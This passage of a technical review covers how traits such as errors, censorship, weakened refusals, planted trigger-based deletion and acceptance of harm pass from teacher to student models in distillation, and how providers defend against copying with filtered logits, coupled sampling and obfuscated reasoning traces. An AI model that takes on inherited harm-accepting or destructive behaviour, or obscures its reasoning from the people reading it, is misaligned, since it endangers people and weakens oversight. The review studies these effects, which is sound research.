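Suppose the correct letter after "th" is "e", but the teacher gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "e" only 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the student settles at 0.63 for "a" and 0.37 for "e", so it repeats the mistake. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it gives "e" a probability of 0.93. The teacher adds little when it is right, because the label already pulls the student to the same answer, but only the teacher pulls the student towards the teacher's particular errors.

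Mason-Williams and colleagues tested nearly this case by training a teacher on text with every "the" changed to "tha". On ordinary text, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. Its students wrote it 436 times on average with $\alpha = 0.9$, compared with 106 for models trained without the teacher.

Despite the asymmetry, distillation can make a student more accurate. In the Shakespeare experiment, accuracy rose from 57.4% without a teacher to 58.1% at $\alpha = 0.9$. The measure is somewhat biased towards errors, because a control model that already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers leaves little room for that agreement to rise. The researchers present the gradient argument as a mechanism that fits their results, and do not claim that errors must always pass this way.

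One of their results is relevant to making outputs less informative. They raised the temperature at which the student matched the teacher from 1 to 4, which blurs the differences between the teacher's probabilities. This cut the largest gain in agreement from 1.85 to 0.11 points on correct predictions, but only from 6.32 to 2.20 points on errors. The student therefore lost nearly all of the benefit but kept about a third of the harm. However, the trainer made this change, not a provider defending its model, and the student also had correct labels. A copier who has only the teacher's text can remove errors only where the answers can be checked.

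### When the student comes from another maker

CTGT, a company that offers its own finance models, reported a case in which an unwanted trait did not pass from teacher to student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open American model, on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked matched pairs of questions, one about something politically sensitive in China, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American laboratories scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

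On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher for censorship on the Chinese questions than on the matched ones. The gap for GPT-OSS was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after it. The matched questions help distinguish a model that avoids Chinese topics from one that avoids difficult topics in general. Yu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek on their own machines, which rules out filters added by a hosting company.

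CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It promotes the finance models from the same project, and banks would be less willing to use them if they had inherited Chinese censorship along with the financial skill. But it released its questions, code and model weights, so others can check the measurement.

The narrow training data are a bigger limitation of this result than the company's interest. DeepSeek has few occasions to censor anything in financial reasoning, and Askin and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggests that narrow data transmit less. GPT-OSS may also have learned little from DeepSeek, since another copy trained on corrected versions of its own work reached the same financial score. Censorship of Chinese topics is also conditional, appearing only when those topics come up. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students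 inherited none of that behaviour, although the teacher itself had learned it only weakly.

In *Imprinting*, university researchers Tang and Yen got a very different result with another trait. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its objective and the other to avoid the risk. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and only correct answers went into the students' training data. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, none of which shared the teacher's base model.

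In the test, each model ran an operation and had to choose between its objective and human safety. The harm-avoiding teacher chose safety in 56% of cases and the harm-accepting one in 25%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 31% for their Qwen students, and 52% and 28% for their Granite students. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher also avoided harm more often than the same model did before distillation. Compliance with openly harmful requests showed no consistent change, but the two teachers hardly differed on this, so there was little difference to pass on.

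These differences were hard to remove. Leaving out the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. The gap remained in every pairing when another model rewrote the answers, although paraphrasing had destroyed the signal in some earlier experiments. The choice of rewriting model also affected behaviour. With the unmodified teacher's answers, the Qwen student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when Ministral did the rewriting and rose by 18.6 when Granite did. A provider that rewrites its outputs to hinder copying could shift students' behaviour in the same way.

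Later safety training based on comparisons between better and worse replies made all the tested students avoid harm more often. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the unmodified teacher.

The effect was much weaker with a Mistral teacher, and two Granite students taught by opposite versions of that teacher hardly differed. Dang and colleagues' result between model families is weaker still. Their Qwen student chose destructive actions in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training, but one of the three runs ended well below the starting rate. They ran no control for this pairing, and in the Llama experiments one control student gained 15 points even though it had no deletion bias to inherit.

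### Rival laboratories and in-house students

The table shows the main results as the share of the teacher's trait that reached a student trained on the teacher's text. The figures for *Imprinting* are the gap between the two students divided by the gap between their teachers. Only König and colleagues calculated a ratio themselves, and the traits and tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

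| Trait and study | Same base model? | Training text | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened refusals, Qwen (König and colleagues) | Yes | Harmless questions | up to 0.61 |
| Weakened refusals, Llama (König and colleagues) | Yes | Harmless questions | up to 0.32 |
| Harmful answers (Askin and colleagues) | Yes | General prompts, screened | 0.66 |
| Harmful answers (Askin and colleagues) | Yes | Mathematics, screened | 0.25 |
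| Acceptance of harm, Qwen student (*Imprinting*) | No | Correct science and mathematics answers | 0.88 |
| Acceptance of harm, Granite student (*Imprinting*) | No | Correct science and mathematics answers | 0.75 |
| Censorship (Yu and colleagues) | No | Financial reasoning | about 0 |

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why a shared base model helps, but the table shows that a large share of the misalignment can also pass without one. The effect of the data is clearest in Askin and colleagues' two rows, where the same teachers transmitted far less through mathematics. Yet *Imprinting* found strong transfer through similar questions, so narrow data do not reliably prevent it. Screening for harmful content did not prevent transfer in any study that tried it. Transfer rose more than proportionally with the strength of the teacher's trait in König and colleagues' experiment, but the strongly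 censored DeepSeek passed on nothing measurable.

Most of these experiments resemble a developer distilling its own models. Both König and colleagues and Askin and colleagues gave teacher and student the same starting point, and on-policy training needs the teacher's token probabilities, which only the developer has if the model is closed. The developer can also test the teacher before using it. Researchers planted most of the traits in these experiments, but *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that students distilled from publicly released vision-language models inherited their teachers' own biases and failure modes.

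A rival laboratory has only the teacher's text and usually trains a different base model. Yu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this because nobody had altered the teacher, but its data were much narrower than the coding, tool use and grading data that Anthropic says the accused laboratories collected. *Imprinting* used text from a deliberately altered teacher and students of at most 8 billion parameters. If its result holds for larger models and broader data, a laboratory that copies a careful model will also pass some of that care to its own model, even if it collects no refusals. Measures that stop the copy from learning would then block this benefit along with the capabilities.

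## Can outputs be made harder to learn from without changing what honest users receive?

A defence that left honest users' answers unchanged would also leave the model's safe behaviour unchanged. But a provider often can't tell a copier from an honest user. If it answers every request by a fixed rule, possibly a random one, that ignores who is asking, then a copier and an honest user who send the same questions get answers drawn from the same probability distribution. The copier can then do anything with those answers that the honest user could, including train a model.

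A defence cannot make the same set of answers good training data for an honest user and bad training data for a copier. But most honest users don't train models, and they may not need everything a student model needs. Some defences remove details of the output probabilities that a person who wants only the answer would not miss. Another changes how the answers sent to different accounts relate to one another, which someone with a single account never sees. Each defence assumes that honest users can do without something, but people who test models for safety may need it.

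### Copying as a form of learning

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, gave the problem a formal shape. A server holds a model $f^*$ from a known class of models. An adversary asks at most $q$ questions, sees only the answers, and produces a copy $\hat f$. It carries out an $\epsilon$-extraction attack with confidence $\gamma$ if, for every $f^*$ in the class,

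$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \epsilon\right] \ge \gamma$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ measures how far the copy is from the original.

Active learning, an older branch of machine learning, has almost the same definition as model extraction. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled so that it needs fewer of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any active learner that can invent its own questions is therefore also an extraction attack, with the same number of questions and the same confidence.

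Suppose a bank's model approves every application with a score above some cut-off between 0 and 1, and a copier wants to find the cut-off to within a thousandth. The copier asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough. Someone learning from random applications would need on the order of a thousand.

The bank could reverse one answer in ten at random to protect itself. The copier can then ask each question nine times and take the majority answer. By the binomial formula, the whole search succeeds more than 99% of the time and takes 90 questions instead of ten. If the bank always gives the same answer to a repeated question, the copier can ask about slightly different scores. But an honest applicant who asks once gets the wrong decision 10% of the time.

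Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the same pattern when they copied classifiers that divide their inputs with a flat boundary. At Amazon's prices, most of these cost $0.09 to extract without a defence and $3.65 when the server added noise that did not depend on the question. Noise that did depend on the question worked better against active learners, whose invented questions differ from ordinary ones. But it failed against a passive learner, which trains on ordinary examples it has not chosen strategically. Because such a learner behaves like an honest user, any rule that stops it also affects honest users.

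From this, they suggest that there is "no free lunch" and that a provider might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction, but they leave a full investigation to later work. Their framework assumes that the adversary knows the class of models, that the class contains the original, and that the adversary's effort is measured only by the number of questions asked. Nobody has an algorithm that provably recovers a large language model from a practical number of questions, so the question counts above don't apply to these models. The indistinguishability argument still applies because it doesn't depend on the kind of model.

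### Predictions that reveal only the label

The output probabilities are an obvious place to look for information that is useful to a student model but not to an ordinary user. When Hinton and colleagues' classifier was shown a BMW, it gave "garbage truck" a small probability that varied from picture to picture. If every BMW received the same probabilities, the student would learn little more than it could from the labels.

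Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, measure this variation. Let $q_x$ be the classifier's predicted probabilities for input $x$, and $s_y$ their average over all inputs whose correct label is $y$. The conditional mutual information between the input $X$ and the predicted label $\hat Y$, given the correct label $Y$, is

$$I(X;\hat Y \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\sum_i q_X(i)\,\log\frac{q_X(i)}{s_Y(i)}\right]$$

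The sum is large when the prediction for an input differs a lot from the average for its label, and zero when the two are identical.

For example, a model might sort photographs of skin into "harmless" and "suspicious". Two photographs are equally likely, and the correct label for both is "harmless". The model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the first and (0.6, 0.4) for the second, so the average is (0.75, 0.25). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from that average is 0.105 bits for the first photograph and 0.078 for the second, which gives a conditional mutual information of 0.09 bits. If the provider replaces both predictions with (0.75, 0.25), the conditional mutual information falls to zero, and a student can no longer tell from the predictions which photograph was the doubtful one.

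A clinic cannot either. Suppose the original predictions were accurate, so that 90% of photographs like the first are harmless and 60% of those like the second are. A clinic that sends a photograph to a specialist whenever the model is less than 80% sure would originally send only the second kind, but after the merger it sends both. The provider could also reach zero by replacing both predictions with (1, 0), which still gives the correct label for both photographs. The clinic would then send neither kind, and would miss the 40% of the second kind that are not harmless.

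These two mergers affect calibration very differently. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both kinds, 75% of its photographs are harmless. A model that always gives a 75% probability of "harmless" is therefore perfectly calibrated, while one that always gives 100% is overconfident by 25 points. An ordinary calibration test would detect only the second merger.

A logarithmic score would detect both, because it rewards a model for separating sure cases from doubtful ones. In this example, merging at 0.75 worsens the average score by 0.09 bits, which is exactly the amount of information it withholds from the student. This result follows from the example's arithmetic, not from any claim by Ye and colleagues. The result is a small instance of the trade-off in Glukhov and colleagues' theory, in which an honest user with the same question as the adversary loses as much as the adversary does.

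### Training a classifier to hide its doubts

Ye and colleagues add conditional mutual information to the loss on which they train the classifier, so the classifier learns to give similar predictions to all inputs with the same label. A student's trainer can undo part of this by raising the temperature. For example, predictions of 0.999 and 0.99 look nearly identical, but at a temperature of 4 they become 0.85 and 0.76. The training therefore penalises the largest value that a copier could obtain by changing the temperature:

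$$\min_\theta\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_X(Y)\right] + \lambda\,\max_\alpha I(X;\hat Y^{\alpha}\mid Y)\right\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $\alpha$ is one divided by the temperature and may differ between labels, $\hat Y^\alpha$ is the rescaled prediction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

A teacher model is called undistillable if no student trained on its probabilities beats the same student trained without it. The student without a teacher learns from the correct labels with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others. Across eight teacher-student pairs and three image datasets, none of seven distillation methods beat this baseline when the teacher was trained with the new training method. With each of the other defences tested, at least one distillation method beat the baseline in every pairing.

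The margins are narrow. The best copy of a protected teacher fell short of the baseline by less than 0.3 percentage points in every pairing, while the best copies of the other teachers exceeded it by between 0.02 and 1.5 points. In one pairing where chance might have explained the result, five further runs all came out in the same direction, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. But Ye and colleagues say they tried 13 strengths of label smoothing and chose one whose accuracy exceeded that of the copies, which favours their conclusion. The main comparison has no unprotected teacher, so it doesn't show how much the copier lost.

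"Undistillable" also means only that the teacher adds nothing for someone who already has the correct labels, which a person copying a language model usually lacks. A classifier whose predictions are close to the correct labels is still a good source of labels. Knockoff Nets, one of the seven methods, trains the student on the teacher's replies to inputs the copier has chosen. With protected teachers that were 74% and 79% accurate on a set of 100 image classes, its students reached 61% to 67%. In one pairing, the protected teacher produced a better student with this method than any of the other seven defences did.

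Ye and colleagues measured calibration on one network and one set of images. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 9.4% after ordinary training, 11.2% with their method, 16.5% with a rival defence and 21.5% for a teacher trained with label smoothing. The protected network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and its predictions were less extreme on average, so the method did not make this classifier wildly overconfident. However, the skin example shows that calibration error can stay low even when a model stops separating sure cases from doubtful ones, and the paper reports no measure that would reveal this on new images.

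### The same idea in language models

For a language model, the "label" is the correct next token, and the variation in its probabilities reflects everything else in the text so far. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and put a filter after it. The filter multiplies the vector of logits $Z$ by a learned matrix $\mathcal M$ before the provider releases them:

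$$Z' = \mathcal M Z, \qquad I(X;Z\mid Y) \ge I(X;Z'\mid Y)$$

The inequality, Fang and colleagues' main theorem, holds because processing an output cannot add information about the input. But it holds for every matrix, including one that changes nothing and one that doubles every logit, which a copier could reverse by halving them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the filter removes any information. Fang and colleagues build their matrix by adding a small correction to the identity matrix, and most matrices of that form can be inverted. If theirs can, the filter preserves all the information in the theorem's sense, although a student that doesn't know the matrix may still struggle to use it.

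Their definition also behaves differently from that of Ye and colleagues, because it uses the whole vector of logits instead of a predicted label. In the skin example it would give 1 bit, since either vector is enough to identify the photograph. It would still give 1 bit if the two predictions were 0.90 and 0.89. The value would fall only if the two vectors became identical, so it is a poor measure of how much a student can learn in practice.

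The filter's effect therefore depends on its training. One part of the training loss keeps the probability of the correct next token high, to preserve accuracy. The other part uses a stand-in student model. Fang and colleagues compute the directions in which the original and filtered logits would push the student's parameters, and train the matrix to increase the angle between them. In one run the angle settled at about 102 degrees, so the filtered logits pushed slightly against the original direction. They concede that they have no proof that this reduces the information in the logits, and the method is closer to misdirecting the student's training than to withholding information from it.

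The table shows the accuracy of students from the Qwen2.5 family on two sets of mathematics problems. The second column gives their accuracy after training only on correct worked answers. The other columns give the best result from four distillation methods, which also used those answers.

| Problems and student | Worked answers only (%) | With original logits (%) | With filtered logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
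| GSM8K, 3B | 68.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 58.8 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 36.5 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| MATH-500, 3B | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 29.6 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 20.8 | 25.8 | 19.8 |

The filter lowered every student's best score. On the harder problems, students did worse with distillation than without it. But two of the three students still gained from the teacher on GSM8K, and two students did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By Ye and colleagues' standard, the teacher remained distillable in four of the 13 student-test combinations in the main experiments.

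The filter also made answers less accurate for honest users, lowering the teacher's own accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues had the teacher always choose its most probable token, so they did not test how the filter changes replies when a model samples from its probabilities, as most services do. They report no measure of calibration, truthfulness or refusal. Whether the filter could weaken refusals depends on how much it changes the probability of the words that begin one, which the mathematics and knowledge tests do not measure.

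The filter would also help fewer providers than the results suggest. Closed models rarely release their probabilities, and the experiments don't cover student models that train on text alone. When a provider does release probabilities, honest users often use them to judge how sure the model is, so the assumption that users need only the answer is wrong for these people.

### Giving every account the same luck

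A provider can control the random choices that turn probabilities into text without changing any of the probabilities. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) use this control in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* to target copiers who spread their questions over many accounts.

If a model's reply were the roll of a die, the provider could write down a secret list of fair rolls, say 4, 1, 6, and give every account the same list in the same order. Each customer would see fair, independent rolls. A copier who opened three accounts and collected three rolls from each would have nine results, but they would be the same three rolls repeated.

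For a language model, Diao and colleagues write a reply as $x = G(q, \epsilon)$, where $q$ is the question, $\epsilon$ is the random noise used in sampling, and $G$ is the unchanged model. For each request the provider then does the following:

1. It assigns the question to a group of questions with similar meaning, using a secret rule.
2. It adds one to its count of this account's questions in that group.
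3. It computes a seed from the group and the count, and generates the noise from the seed with a secret key.
4. It runs the model with that noise and returns the reply.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its replies are independent and follow the model's own probabilities. The proof of this assumes only that nobody can distinguish the generated noise from true randomness. But the fifth question about fractions from one account uses the same noise as the fifth from any other account, so if the two questions have the same wording, the replies are identical.

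The first theorem covers the simplest case, in which everyone sends the same request. A copier has $K$ accounts and asks $T$ questions from each. The theorem bounds the gap between the student's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data:

$$\text{independent replies: } 2\mathfrak R_{KT} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2KT}} \qquad\qquad \text{coupled replies: } 2\mathfrak R_{T} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2T}}$$

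Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how easily the student could fit pure noise in $n$ examples, and for many kinds of model it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The coupled bound is then larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or about 7 for 50 accounts. A higher upper bound does not by itself prove that a student does worse, but the conclusion still holds in this simple case because the copier has only $T$ different replies.

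The second theorem allows different questions. If the copier's questions fall into $N$ groups, the bound becomes

$$2\mathfrak R_{NT} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2NT}} + 2L_\ell(1+L_G)R + \Delta$$

$R$ is the greatest distance between a question and the centre of its group. $L_G$ and $L_\ell$ limit how fast the reply and the loss can change as the question changes, and $\Delta$ covers chance variation in how many questions fall into each group. By this bound, the copier does worse when it has far more accounts than groups.

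This result is weaker than the first. The term with $R$ grows when the groups are badly made, but bad groups would also make the coupling less effective and so help the copier. A higher bound therefore doesn't always mean a better defence. The theorem also assumes that a small change to a question makes only a small change to the reply. That is plausible for images, but in text, one different word near the start of a reply can substantially change the rest.

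### How much the copier loses

In the language experiments, Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher. It rewrote each training question in nine other ways and answered all ten versions, either with independent noise or with a 70% chance of shared noise for questions in the same group. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of the student's improvement that remained when noise could be shared.

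| Test and student | Before (%) | Independent replies (%) | Coupled replies (%) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval (code), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

The copier kept more than half of the benefit in every row. The paper's discussion reports GSM8K improvements of 11.2 and 35.1 points under coupling, but the accuracies in its table imply 19.1 and 36.4, so either the discussion or the table must be wrong.

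The theorem doesn't account for these losses because it applies only when there are far fewer groups than accounts, and the mathematics tests used 7,500 groups with ten versions of each question. Repetition in the training data may have caused some of the losses, since a student that sees nearly identical answers several times can start to memorise them. A copier could delete the repeats. The experiments did not include a student trained on only one version of each question, which would have shown how much repetition contributed.

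In the image experiments, the defence did little to hinder copying unless the coupling was strong. The copier used 50 accounts to collect a million images from a teacher, and the researchers scored its student by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The student scored 8.5 with independent noise and 9.2 when 70% of the noise's variance was shared and 70% of the questions went to the right group. The score rose to 21.1 when both figures were 90%, and to 29.8 with complete coupling.

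A copier who works from a single account loses nothing. Diao and colleagues argue that the provider would notice the volume, which is reasonable for a laboratory that wants millions of replies but less so for a person who wants one narrow skill. They also concede that a copier who worked out the groups could send all similar questions from the same account, or rephrase them so that they fall into different groups. A copier could partly do the first without knowing the secret rule, by sending algebra questions from one account and geometry questions from another.

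### The auditor with many accounts

An auditor who looks for rare failures needs many independent replies. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular request once in 1,000 times. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 independent replies is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If all 1,000 replies use the same noise, the auditor gets a single reply repeated 1,000 times, and the chance is only 0.1%.

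The construction in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* causes this loss only when the auditor combines replies from different accounts. Replies to a single account stay independent of each other, however many the auditor collects. The table shows four ways to collect 1,000 replies to the same wording under complete coupling.

| Accounts | Questions from each | Different random draws | Chance of seeing the failure |
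|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

Diao and colleagues do not calculate these figures, which are inferred from the construction. They would be less severe in practice if the coupling were incomplete or the auditor varied the wording. With a 70% chance of shared noise, as in the language experiments, an auditor using 1,000 accounts to ask one question each would get about 300 different draws and find the failure 26% of the time.

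An auditor who didn't know about the coupling would also be too confident in the result. Suppose 50 accounts each ask 20 times and the model refuses half the time. If all 1,000 replies were independent, the standard error of the measured refusal rate would be 1.6 percentage points. Coupling leaves only 20 different draws, which raises it to 11 points. The increase is a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, the same factor by which coupling weakens the copier's bound. Auditors and copiers who pool accounts are doing the same thing, so the defence cannot hinder copiers without also hindering auditors.

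An informed auditor can avoid this problem by asking all the similar questions from one account. That may not be possible if the provider limits how much an account can ask, or if many volunteers each test the model from their own accounts. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that large academic evaluations would see less variety, and recommend that providers offer them separate access without coupling. This would restore the lost variety, but the provider would then know who was testing. An auditor may want to use ordinary accounts to check that the provider treats ordinary customers the same way.

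Coupling also changes how failures are distributed among users. If 1,000 people each ask the model the same question for the first time, and it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of answering dangerously, independent sampling would give one person a dangerous answer on average. With complete coupling the average is the same, but either nobody gets the dangerous answer or all 1,000 do. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked on the fourth attempt could tell others to try it four times from a new account. A developer could reproduce a reported failure just as easily, which would help to fix it. The paper discusses neither effect, and both weaken when people word their questions differently.

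### Which safe behaviour is preserved

| Defence | Refusal | Truthfulness | Calibration | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier training (Ye and colleagues) | Does not apply | Accuracy measured, slightly higher | Measured on one network, slightly worse | Does not apply |
| Filtered logits (Fang and colleagues) | Not tested | Only task accuracy measured; down 3.4 points on MATH-500 | Not tested | A few sample solutions, no measurement |
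| Coupled sampling, one account (Diao and colleagues) | Proved unchanged | Proved unchanged | Proved unchanged | Proved unchanged |
| Coupled sampling, pooled accounts | Average unchanged, rare failures harder to find | Same | Average unchanged, estimates less certain | Not tested |

The proof for coupled sampling covers all four properties because it applies to the probability of every possible reply, including any refusal or reasoning trace. Coupled sampling therefore also preserves the model's faults. No comparable proof exists for the methods based on conditional mutual information, and a general one is unlikely because those methods are designed to change the probabilities. In the skin example, the information a student would learn from was the same information the clinic used to decide when to call a specialist.

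## What happens to reasoning traces that are altered to hinder copying?

Coupled sampling does not hinder a copier who works from a single account, so a provider has to change the text itself to hinder one. Antidistillation is any method that makes outputs less useful for training a student model while keeping them usable. Much of the work on it alters the reasoning trace, which is usually more useful than the answer for training a student. But users and overseers also read the trace to find out how the model reached its answer.

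### How Antidistillation Sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. It favours tokens that are likely under the teacher's own probabilities but would make a student trained on them worse. The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small open model, whose parameters it can inspect, as a stand-in.

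Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's parameters, $p_\theta$ its probabilities, and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on the kind of problem the provider wants to protect, such as school mathematics. Suppose the stand-in takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a token $x$ that the teacher might write after the text $c$. The harm this does is

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

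A positive value means that training on $x$ would make the stand-in worse at mathematics. Computing this directly would take a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. For small steps, however,

$$\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta} \approx \nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid c) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x\mid c) - \log p_\theta(x\mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

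where $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The provider computes $g$ once and stores a second copy of the stand-in with the parameters $\theta + \epsilon g$, which make it slightly worse at mathematics. It then only has to compare the two copies' probabilities at each position. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the same bad direction.

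Writing $\hat\Delta(x)$ for the last expression, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $T$ for the temperature, the teacher picks its next token with probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log q(x\mid c)}{T} + \lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defence, and zero gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the adjustment multiplies the odds of a harmful token by nine. If the teacher gave that token a probability of 1%, it rises to about 8%. If the teacher gave that token and one other 50% each, the harmful token rises to 90%. The adjustment therefore has most effect where several tokens are plausible and least where the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one, as it often does for the result of a sum. This may help to explain how the arithmetic in a trace can stay correct when the wording has become incoherent.

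### What the teacher and the student lose

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a model from a different family, Llama, as the student. The teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

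In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reran the method with the same teacher and student to compare it with their own, CALA. The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the student scored 43.5% before distillation. A language model scored the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether the mathematics was right.

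| Traces | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| Ordinary sampling, high temperature | 59.8 | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, mildest | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, stronger | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| CALA, mildest | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
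| CALA, stronger | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| CALA, strongest | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

Random noise is a poor defence because the high temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by 30 points and the student's hardly at all. Antidistillation Sampling and CALA are better targeted, but at their mildest settings they gave no clear protection. At the stronger settings, the teacher lost about ten points of accuracy. By subtraction, the student then lost roughly half of the gain it would have made from ordinary traces when the defence was Antidistillation Sampling, and 70% when it was CALA. Only the strongest settings left the student worse off than with no distillation, and at those settings more than three in ten of the teacher's answers were wrong.

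The protection was weaker on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the student kept at least 70% of its gain even at the strongest settings.

### Other ways to alter a trace

In CALA, Dao and colleagues train a small adapter that adjusts the teacher's logits and leaves the teacher itself unchanged. This avoids running a stand-in student while the model answers, a step that more than tripled the time per batch under Antidistillation Sampling. During training, they temporarily make a stand-in student worse at imitating the teacher's traces, then teach the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened stand-in. Two further terms in the loss keep the teacher close to its original behaviour. When these terms would undo the protection, the training rule adds the smallest correction that preserves a set amount of it. The provider can then turn the adapter's effect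 up or down without retraining.

Dao and colleagues tested a copier who cleans up the traces by discarding the 20% with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. At the strongest setting, this raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6% for CALA, slightly above its score before distillation, and from 38.6% to 41.3% for Antidistillation Sampling. These figures come from single runs. The team did not test a copier who paraphrases the traces or checks them for errors.

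Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), which appeared in 2025, builds the defence into the teacher's last layer. Its developers retrain that layer so that the teacher still performs well but its probabilities differ as much as possible from a stand-in student's, according to Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Changing the defence's strength requires retraining. When Dao and colleagues reran DOGe, some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% accuracy. The usable versions scored 83% to 87%, and their students 55% to 57%, so the copier lost very little. Ma's and Dao's teams were both promoting rival methods, and neither tested DOGe against a copier who cleans the traces.

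In Ma and colleagues' own method, the teacher answers normally, then a second language model rewrites the reasoning and keeps the final answer. Their first instruction to the rewriting model was simply to make the trace unhelpful for distillation. They then had another model propose better instructions, scored each one by how much it harmed three small student models, and repeated the process. The highest-scoring instruction was to write the trace in dense, formal and technical language, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

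Rewriting the traces had by far the largest effect in any of the studies. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 57.7% with the original traces and 8.6% with the rewritten ones, while a small Qwen student fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. But that model had 120 billion parameters, compared with the teacher's 7 billion, and was better at maths. When the teacher's own model rewrote the traces, the teacher's accuracy stayed at about 88% and the Llama student scored 30.2%.

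The difficult vocabulary may not be the whole explanation. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to solve the problems in that style from the start, students learned almost as well as from normal traces. Either the teacher did not follow the instruction closely, or rewriting the traces removes something besides plain words.

The cleaned-up traces came from a paraphrasing program released in 2021. Paraphrasing made the student models even worse, apparently because it broke up the structure of the reasoning. Giving more weight to the most informative steps didn't help the copier either, and the Llama student scored 5.2% when trained on the final answers alone. Asking a capable language model to restore the reasoning in plain English would be a harder test.

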